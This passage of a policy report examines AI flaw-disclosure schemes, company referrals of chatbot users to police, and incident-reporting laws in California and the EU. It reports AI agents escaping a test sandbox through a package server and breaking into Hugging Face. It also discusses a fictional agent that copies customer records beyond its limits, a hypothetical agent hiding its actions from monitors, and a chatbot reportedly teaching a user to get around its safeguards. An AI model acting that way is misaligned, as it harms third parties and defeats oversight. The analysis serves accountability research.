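Even government auditors can lose accounts and records when they test chatbots. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by posing as people planning attacks. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, one of the companies suspended an investigator's account afterwards. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, though the auditors couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure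 or an error. The suspension is hard to criticise, because the company had good reason to think the user was dangerous. But a graduate student doing similar work could lose her evidence and the account she needs for her research.

In a July 2024 version of its security bounty rules, OpenAI extended safe harbour to research on model issues conducted under its policy, although it would not accept reports of those issues through Bugcrowd or normally pay for them. This is sensible, because a company may not want to pay for every jailbreak but loses little by promising not to punish people who report them. OpenAI did not mention safe harbour in its March 2026 announcement of the Safety Bug Bounty, so a careful researcher would read the programme's full rules before starting.

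A developer's promise binds only the developer. If a researcher's test causes an agent to enter someone else's website, the website's owner can still sue and a prosecutor can still bring charges. OpenAI acknowledges part of this limit in its rules for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, by requiring testers to comply with the terms of any third party involved. As agents do more work on other people's systems, a developer's promise alone will cover less of what researchers need to test.

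A developer can more easily grant safe harbour to a researcher who identifies herself beforehand, because it can mark her account and leave it open. But this gives the developer a say in who tests its models, and a researcher who has publicly criticised the company might prefer not to ask for permission.

### A shared system for flaw reports

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more general solution. Researchers would follow agreed rules of engagement and submit a standard flaw report, with details such as the system's version, the steps to reproduce the behaviour and the policy it violates. Developers would open disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a legal safe harbour. A shared hub would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects.

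The hub matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Suppose a researcher finds a sentence that makes Halden's agent and those of three competitors ignore their limits. At present she has to find four channels, fill in four forms and accept four sets of rules. One developer may pay her, another may say that jailbreaks are out of scope and a third may not answer. With a hub, she would submit one report that reached all four developers. They could then practise coordinated disclosure, in which the developers learn of the flaw privately and the researcher publishes after an agreed time. Companies that build products on the four models would also need a warning, and the researcher probably couldn't list them.

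Software security has a public catalogue, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), that gives each known vulnerability a number so that people in different companies can be sure they are discussing the same one. OpenAI's policy on assigning these numbers excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. Two developers who receive differently worded reports of the same jailbreak may therefore never realise that the reports match.

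Developers could object that a broad programme would bring in more reports than they could handle. Many would be trivial or duplicates, and anyone with a chatbot can now produce a plausible-looking flaw report in seconds. A standard form would speed up sorting, and a developer can insist on evidence, as OpenAI does by requiring a prompt injection to work half the time. Duplicates also have some value once grouped, because 50 people reporting the same failure is evidence of how common it is. But a company with a dozen staff might reasonably say that it can't read and group all the reports.

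Reports that contain dangerous details are harder to share. A hub that stored working jailbreaks for biological weapons would be a target for hackers, and each additional recipient might leak them. The GAO withheld its prompts and techniques for a similar reason. A hub could send a general warning to everyone and the working prompt only to developers whose models are vulnerable, but it can't know which models those are until someone has tried the prompt on them. Depending on its terms, a non-disclosure agreement may also prevent a tester in OpenAI's bio bounty from telling a competitor that her prompt defeats its safeguards too.

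Company lawyers may also be wary, because a plaintiff can use a flaw report, like the candid incident accounts that Hoefer discusses, to show what the developer knew. The usual reply, that knowledge is only damaging if the company does nothing, is convincing for ordinary software, where a developer can fix the bug. It is less convincing for models, because a developer may be unable to remove a weakness completely and could accumulate hundreds of reports of flaws that still exist. But refusing reports wouldn't make the product any safer, and the researcher can always publish. A law protecting companies that receive flaw reports and respond reasonably would probably do more to change the lawyers' advice than another appeal for openness.

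Developers have since adopted parts of the proposal. The *FLARE-AI* project has built a common form, and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has a broader scope than its security programme, though it still excludes jailbreaks, the flaws most likely to affect several companies at once. The nearest thing to a hub is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found. Anthropic says the Forum announced plans in 2026 to share information with organisations beyond its formal members. An industry body can warn its members quickly, but it doesn't necessarily give independent researchers anywhere to send a report.

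Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI already reports vulnerabilities that it discovers in outside software to the companies or volunteers who maintain it. Doing the same for a competitor's model would be a fairly small change in principle, but it would give a rival the results of expensive safety research.

### From a flagged conversation to the police

OpenAI's reports to the police usually begin with the same automated flags and human review that it uses for other misuse. If a reviewer finds a serious violation, OpenAI closes the account, tries to close the user's other accounts and takes steps to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Staff investigate a limited number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria.

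OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The current criteria don't require the user to have named a target, a weapon or a time. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. Futurism complained that OpenAI had not described the system in more detail. The criticism is fair, because reviewers can only refer conversations that the software flags, and outsiders can't tell how often it misses one.

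Companies now have more options between ignoring a user and calling the police. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. After several such chats, the company may pause the account, and it plans to tell the parents if the user is a teenager. Parents know the child and can act without a criminal investigation. However, the charity Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

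Child sexual abuse material follows a separate route. OpenAI reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which reviews each report and forwards it to law enforcement. Kumari describes additional measures in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, including a 24-hour suspension when ChatGPT flags an attempt to obtain such material. Repeat offenders may lose their accounts and be reported to the police. Reviewing a violent conversation is much harder than deciding what an image depicts, because the reviewer has to predict what a stranger will do. Most of the controversy about referrals concerns these predictions.

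OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old Florida man who had spent weeks telling ChatGPT that he would rape and kill his former girlfriend. In May 2026, federal agents gave two months of his messages to the county sheriff, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today. Officers visited the woman and found that she had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him. They arrested him that month, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation.

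In Brazil, police arrested a farmer on suspicion of planning to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had again given information to the FBI, which passed it to the Brazilian Ministry of Justice. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

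The officer who read the Florida messages also noted that ChatGPT's replies were missing, which is a serious defect in a report. "Tell me how he does it" could be part of a murder plan or of a detective story that ChatGPT was helping to write, and the replies might show which. They might also show that ChatGPT encouraged the user, which gives OpenAI an interest in leaving them out, though it could also do so to protect users' privacy. The Florida police could compare the messages with the woman's own evidence, but a recipient without a second source needs the whole conversation.

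### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, then killed herself. The victims were her mother, her half-brother, five students and an education assistant. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

O'Leary (2026), a vice-president of OpenAI, described the decision in a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February. Automated software detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the user but did not tell the police, because it did not identify "credible and imminent planning". CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), an early report in which OpenAI confirmed that staff had considered a referral, is consistent with the letter.

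British Columbia gives a different account in the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*, the province alleges that the reviewers judged the risk credible and recommended a referral, but the company's leaders refused. OpenAI had not yet responded to the complaint, and no court had tested the allegation.

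The conversations would help to settle the matter. OpenAI gave them to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack, but Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* reports that the company refused to show them to the province. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked for information about the interactions in February, opened an investigation in June and issued an order in September. OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Also in September, an American journalist published some of the chats. He found that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026).

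After the ban, she could still use ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but found this account only after her name became public. It then told the police. If OpenAI had found the account earlier, reviewers could have considered a referral again, knowing that she had already lost one account over violence.

O'Leary also admits in the letter that OpenAI would refer the original account to the police if it found the account under its current criteria. OpenAI had begun revising those criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, and so apparently before the attack. O'Leary does not mention any review of accounts the company had already closed. A review would have been worth doing, because when a company lowers its threshold for telling the police, some of its old cases now qualify, and the people concerned may still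 be dangerous.

After meeting Canadian ministers, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with the country's police, better detect returning users and periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems. Direct contacts could save time, since the Florida and Brazilian reports both passed through the FBI. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police, and the province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

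### How readily companies should tell the police

Privacy is a serious reason for caution. People tell chatbots about violent fantasies, write murder stories and ask about massacres they have seen on the news. If they expect to be reported to the police, some who need help will stop talking, and they may not talk to anyone else. People whom a company reports by mistake can also suffer badly. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody before a trial, which is a severe hardship whatever the truth about him.

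Mistakes are also likely because so few users are planning a killing. Suppose a chatbot has 200 million users, 50 of whom are planning one. If the company's screening catches 45 of them and wrongly flags only one in every 100,000 other users, it still flags about 2,000 innocent people, and roughly 98% of its flags are wrong. These figures are invented, but any search for something very rare among hundreds of millions of people has this difficulty, even when the screening is good.

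However, this is an argument against sending automated flags straight to the police, and it is much weaker once trained people have read the conversation and closed the account because of it, as happened in the Tumbler Ridge case. By then the company is considering a small group of people whose conversations alarmed its own staff. If British Columbia is right that the reviewers recommended a referral, a mistake was even less likely.

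Privacy law also did not clearly prevent a call. British Columbia points out that OpenAI had the attacker's name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. The policy did not require it to do so. The province also asserts that one telephone call could have prevented the attack, but nobody can know that, since the police might have visited and found no grounds to act.

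The requirement that danger be imminent is the weakest part of OpenAI's rule. It makes sense for an emergency call, but OpenAI usually applies it at about the time it bans a user, and it may not see that user's conversations again. Someone who plans to kill in eight months won't meet the requirement that day, however credible the plan. It would be better for OpenAI to refer users to the police whenever reviewers find a credible plan to kill, and let the police decide how urgent it is. The police can check for weapons and earlier complaints, which OpenAI's reviewers can't. The police would also need the complete conversation, to protect the user as well as others.

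This would mean reporting more innocent people to the police, and how many more depends on how often reviewers are wrong. OpenAI says that it made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 and that they are disrupting violent plots, but Rijo notes that it did not disclose how many led to arrests or charges. The company has promised a public report on its safeguards every six months from early 2027, but has not listed the figures it will contain. The public can't judge whether the threshold is right without knowing how many referrals led the police to a real plan and how many led them to someone writing fiction.

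## What the law requires to be reported, and to which office

OpenAI sets its own criteria for telling the police about a user, but for a small class of more serious events, laws set the criteria and name the office that receives the report. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Union began enforcing its rules for the largest models that August. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that an agent has broken out of a test. Most existing duties apply only after serious harm, so they don't cover many of the events that alarmed people in 2026.

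### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

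1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.)
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

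A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage.

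An incident involving stolen weights or loss of control must be reported only if it injured at least one person. Only the deception provision applies before any harm occurs. Under that provision, the developer first has to judge whether the model's deception made a catastrophe materially more likely, and two careful researchers could disagree about that after seeing the same deception.

Halden, the fictional developer whose test agent copied customer records from the freight company Portway, probably doesn't have to file an incident report with California. Nobody was hurt, and copying a few hundred records caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The agent ignored its limits but deceived no one. If it had deleted the record of its connection to Portway so that Halden's monitors would miss it, the deception provision might apply. According to GovAI, California officials said that even the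 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the mandatory reporting threshold.

### The deadlines and the report

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), within 15 days of discovering it. The office receives reports through an online portal on its cybersecurity centre's website, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

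If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. That authority need not be the Office of Emergency Services, the state office that specialises in such reports, so a local police force could learn about an uncontrolled agent two weeks before that office does.

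SB 53 doesn't define "discover", and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to define it themselves. If a monitoring system flags an agent's behaviour on the first of the month, an engineer reads the log on the fourth, and the legal team decides on the 20th that the event qualifies, the 15-day reporting period could start on any of those dates. Counting from the legal team's decision gives the company 19 more days than counting from the flag, and the company could delay the deadline further by consulting its lawyers later.

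The report can be short. The state's form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but doesn't have to, so the office could be told that a model caused an injury and never learn why.

Members of the public can also use the portal. Portway could report the theft of its records, but it would have to explain why the theft was a critical safety incident with only an IP address and a download log as evidence. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

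The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large frontier developer that fails to report. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, and far less for the biggest developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty section doesn't mention them.

### Other reports under SB 53

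Large frontier developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives the office in writing. The office may show them only to staff with a specific need to know. Because the summaries cover possible harms, the office can receive one even when no incident has occurred.

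Reports from employees go to a different office, the Attorney General's. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

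A developer may not forbid such disclosures by contract or retaliate against employees who make them. If an employee shows that retaliation probably contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence.

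SB 53's weakness is that its whistleblower protections cover only some employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who builds agents but doesn't assess their risks may not be a covered employee, even though she is most likely to see one misbehave. Kodama and Chen explain that California's general whistleblower law covers any employee in the state who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law, including SB 53. That law would still protect the engineer, but not if the danger she reports is legal.

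Halden's engineer therefore has more protection for reporting the manager's false form than for reporting the agent's behaviour. A large frontier developer must comply with its own published safety framework, so if Halden's framework requires an isolation check before every run, skipping the check violates SB 53. She can tell the Attorney General about the false form whatever her job is. If she reports only that the agent keeps exceeding its limits, she may have no protection. That behaviour may not break any law, and unless it points to a catastrophic risk, reporting it wouldn't qualify for protection even if she were a covered employee.

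Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, a lower standard than the reasonable cause required for a protected disclosure to the Attorney General. The company must update her every month on its investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the employee has accused. Directors should therefore hear about these concerns even if compliance staff don't think they are worth escalating.

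SB 53 lets the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services forward both incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. However, it doesn't require the two offices to compare the reports they receive, even though an employee and her company could report the same event to different offices.

### What the public learns in California

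Incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, internal-use risk summaries and covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The California Legislature justified this by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a working method of attack, but the exemption covers the whole report, including the date and the developer's name.

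From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for covered employees' reports. Both must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

These reports may contain very little at first. If only one company files an incident report, publishing a total would hardly anonymise it. A low total would also be hard to interpret. It might mean that models were behaving well, that harmful events fell outside the four categories, or that the office hadn't reviewed reports from the public.

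### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European AI Office without undue delay. This requirement generally covers companies with a model that is deployed in the EU and was trained using at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. One way to comply is to follow a Code of Practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign and must show by other adequate means that it complies.

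Kodama and Chen list the Code's deadlines, which depend on the harm:

| Serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Somebody's death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, whether to people's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

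The rules treat a power cut as more urgent than a death, probably because others can still limit the damage from a power cut or a stolen model, whereas it takes time to establish that a model contributed to a death.

The EU also asks for much more than California after the first report. A signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The reports must describe the chain of events, the root cause, any patterns in the developer's monitoring of the model, and the corrective measures it has taken or recommends. These details are far more useful to a regulator trying to prevent a second incident than a short statement that the first one happened. The developer must keep its documentation for at least five years.

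The Act is less clear about which incidents count as serious. Fischer and Presta point out that its definition arguably excludes the Hugging Face break-in, which didn't kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The European Commission's guidelines say that cybersecurity breaches can be serious incidents, but they aren't binding. OpenAI did notify the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. If Halden's agent had broken into a company in Rotterdam, Halden might therefore have had five days to report it or no duty to report it at all, and a cautious lawyer would have told Halden to report.

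### Three ways to reach the AI Office

Individuals and other companies can also contact the AI Office, but through different channels depending on who they are.

The European Commission's whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or to a provider of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. Recipients of anonymous reports often can't ask the sender questions, but the tool has a secure inbox where the office can do so and the whistleblower can follow the report's progress without giving a name.

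Any person or organisation can use the complaints tool, but not anonymously. Complainants must give their contact details, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description of the suspected breach, and they receive a reference number. If a complaint belongs with a national authority, the AI Office may refer it there with the complainant's consent. The European Commission tells people not to use this form for breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which contain the main duties of general-purpose model developers, including the duty to report serious incidents.

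The third channel is for downstream providers, companies that build their own AI systems on somebody else's model. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they can complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, including failure to report a serious incident. They must identify themselves, explain why they qualify as downstream providers and give reasons for the complaint. That could be uncomfortable for a small firm whose whole product depends on the developer it is accusing.

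Portway doesn't fit any of these channels well. It can't use the whistleblower tool to say that Halden failed to report the break-in, because it has no professional connection to Halden, and it can't use the downstream channel, because it hasn't built anything on Halden's model. Portway can use the complaints tool, but not for this complaint. It could still go to the police or a data protection authority, or write to the AI Office outside these channels. Victims ought to have a form of their own, because they are often the first to know that something happened.

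Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has protected employees whose contracts fall under EU law when they report breaches of the AI Act. Before then, staff at companies that had signed the Code relied mainly on their employer's commitment not to retaliate if they gave a competent authority information about systemic risks. The Code also requires signatories to remind workers of their whistleblower policy every year. Kodama and Chen suggest consulting a lawyer before using an internal or external channel, and note that many whistleblowing lawyers offer a free first consultation.

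The table sets out the main reports that California and the EU require or invite.

| Report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: incident | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records law; annual aggregate from 2027 |
| California: urgent incident | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours from discovery | Police or another appropriate authority | No specific rule in SB 53 |
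| California: internal use | Developer's assessment of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records law |
| California: employee to the state | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or violation of SB 53 | None | Attorney General | Exempt from public records law; annual aggregate from 2027 |
| California: employee to the company | Same as above, on a good-faith belief | None for the employee; monthly updates from the company | Developer, then its officers and directors | Internal |
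| EU: serious incident | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | No duty to share lessons routinely across the industry |
| EU: whistleblower tool | Suspected breach of the AI Act | None | AI Office | Confidential; reporter may stay anonymous |
| EU: complaints tool | Suspected breach, except of Articles 53 to 55 | None | AI Office | Confidential; complainant gives a name |
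| EU: downstream channel | Suspected breach of Articles 53 to 55 | None | AI Office | Confidential; complainant gives a name |

### New York, Illinois and the federal government

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with the only other state laws of this type, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Fischer and Presta say that both laws define an incident essentially as California does, and that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. New York and Illinois will therefore receive reports sooner, but probably not many more of them. The RAISE Act lacks whistleblower protections, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, so employees in New York will have to rely on other laws.

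A single disaster could trigger most of these duties. Suppose that in 2027 an agent escapes its developer's control and cuts the power to several districts, and a patient who depends on a ventilator at home dies. If all the laws applied, the developer would have 24 hours to warn the police or another authority if more lives were in danger, two days to report the power cut to the AI Office, 72 hours to notify New York and Illinois, ten days to report the death to the AI Office, and 15 days to notify California's Office of Emergency Services. During the first two days, lawyers would need a description of the failure from the same engineers who were trying to stop it.

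SB 53 partly remedies this duplication. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. That standard need not require any report to California, so the state could stop receiving reports from developers that choose it. California could still penalise a large developer that broke the federal standard, but might find the violation harder to detect.

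There isn't yet an obvious federal standard to designate. In October 2026, after Anthropic revealed that a model under test had submitted visa applications to a real government website, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that the force then asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. A company can't easily comply until it knows which incidents it must report and whom to contact.

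The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it and committed to what Fischer and Presta describe as four layers of controls and audits. Those audits may well uncover incidents that a company missed or kept quiet, but the accord creates no legal duty to report them to a government office by a set date.

Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if no one has broken a law, so it would help the engineer whom California's definition of a covered employee leaves out. Congress had not passed it when Sayidali and colleagues argued for federal protection in 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027,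 its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### How much developers should have to report

The first argument for narrow triggers is that broad ones would produce too many reports. Suppose a developer runs two million agent tasks a day, and in one of every 100,000 an agent opens a file or web page that it shouldn't have. If the law required a report each time, that company would send 20 a day, or more than 7,000 a year. Most would be trivial, and a small state office might overlook the one that mattered. The engineers writing the reports would also have less time to fix the agent. These numbers are invented, but agents do a great deal of work and minor mistakes are common.

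Companies also worry about legal exposure. California's exemption keeps incident reports away from newspapers, but the Office of Emergency Services can share them with other state agencies. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Lawyers aware of that suit may advise companies to report only what the law clearly requires. Broad reporting duties could also discourage companies from looking for problems, since SB 53's time limit for reporting doesn't start until they discover one.

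The case for wide triggers is that near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Whether anyone dies when an agent enters the wrong computer depends largely on what that computer does. Halden's agent found a freight company's server with a factory-set password. It could just as easily have found a hospital's, through the same flaw in the agent and the same hole in the test network. Under SB 53, the state would hear about the flaw and the hole only after the hospital's patients were harmed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents. Its working definition aims to cover most events of interest and agrees with the literature on safety science, though the paper doesn't claim that the definition is ready for a statute.

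GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, rules on which data a developer must preserve, and more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to its developer. Attribution would help Portway, which has no way of knowing that Halden exists. GovAI also wants governments to check that developers carry out their plans to fix failures and that other companies learn from those failures.

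*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, is broadly sympathetic to SB 53 but provides another argument for wider reporting. It explains that legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks, and that SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they need to choose better. It concludes that California must ensure the government receives sufficient information about serious incidents. If a year of agents breaking into other companies' systems leads to few or no mandatory reports, the law isn't producing much of that evidence.

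The case for wide reporting is stronger, but requiring reports of the most trivial events would produce too many. A developer should have to report promptly whenever its model enters an outside system without permission, as in Halden's break-in, or deliberately evades monitoring, whether or not anyone is hurt. It could log lesser departures from instructions, such as an agent opening the wrong spreadsheet, and send the state a quarterly summary, as it already does for internal-use risks.

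GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which would limit a company's legal exposure from reporting, to encourage early and candid reports. A sensible version would stop plaintiffs and prosecutors from using the report itself against the company, but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. Complete immunity would go too far, because a careless developer could then escape liability for a break-in by reporting it quickly.

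Wider triggers would still miss incidents involving smaller models. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its computing threshold, but doesn't require it. Responding to New York's rules in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this kind of limit leaves a serious gap. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration that models anyone can download and run locally could power an adaptive worm, a program that spreads from device to device and changes its strategy as it goes. They call for independent incident reporting because a freely available model may have no developer watching how people use it. Putting the duty on the developer would be hard in such cases, because the developer may know less than the victim.

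Support for changing SB 53 extends beyond its critics. In August 2026, OpenAI called on the state to amend it. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a review by state officials and four outside experts. They include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a state power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). According to CalMatters, they would also cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

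The extension to contractors would fix a gap, since the person running a dangerous test may not be the developer's employee. The 48-hour deadline would bring earlier warnings, but a company often knows very little two days after an incident, and uncertainty over when it "discovered" the incident would matter much more than it does under the 15-day deadline. California should define "discovered" and require follow-up reports, as the EU's Code does, or it will receive reports sooner but with less information in them.

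SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review only the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer each year. A broader definition of a critical safety incident will have to come from the Legislature, which was due to return on 7 December. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to follow through on the recommendations. Wiblin, who supports the plan and wants parts of it to go further, thinks Congress is unlikely to override California's rules and that a court challenge is the greater risk.

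## How reports of the 2026 AI agent break-ins travelled

During 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into computer systems their developers had not meant them to enter. None of the first cases, at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, triggered California's reporting law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The people involved therefore decided for themselves how to report the break-ins, and the news sometimes took months to reach the systems' owners.

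### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. They collected passwords and access keys and downloaded private code. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was running a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. They got out through Artifactory, a program meant to supply them with software packages.

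Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible. Its staff first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so they ran a freely available model on their own computers instead.

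OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. On either date, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents had carried out the attack.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July about agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace these credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI concluded that its agents were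 probably the attackers, told Hugging Face that day, and told the public on 21 July.

Each company had half the evidence, like Halden and Portway in the fictional case, and they compared what they had only because OpenAI called about the stolen credentials. Until then, even a careful outside observer could record only half of what had happened. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry dated 20 July in a public database of AI incidents, describes the attack without naming a developer.

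### Warnings that did not reach OpenAI's leaders

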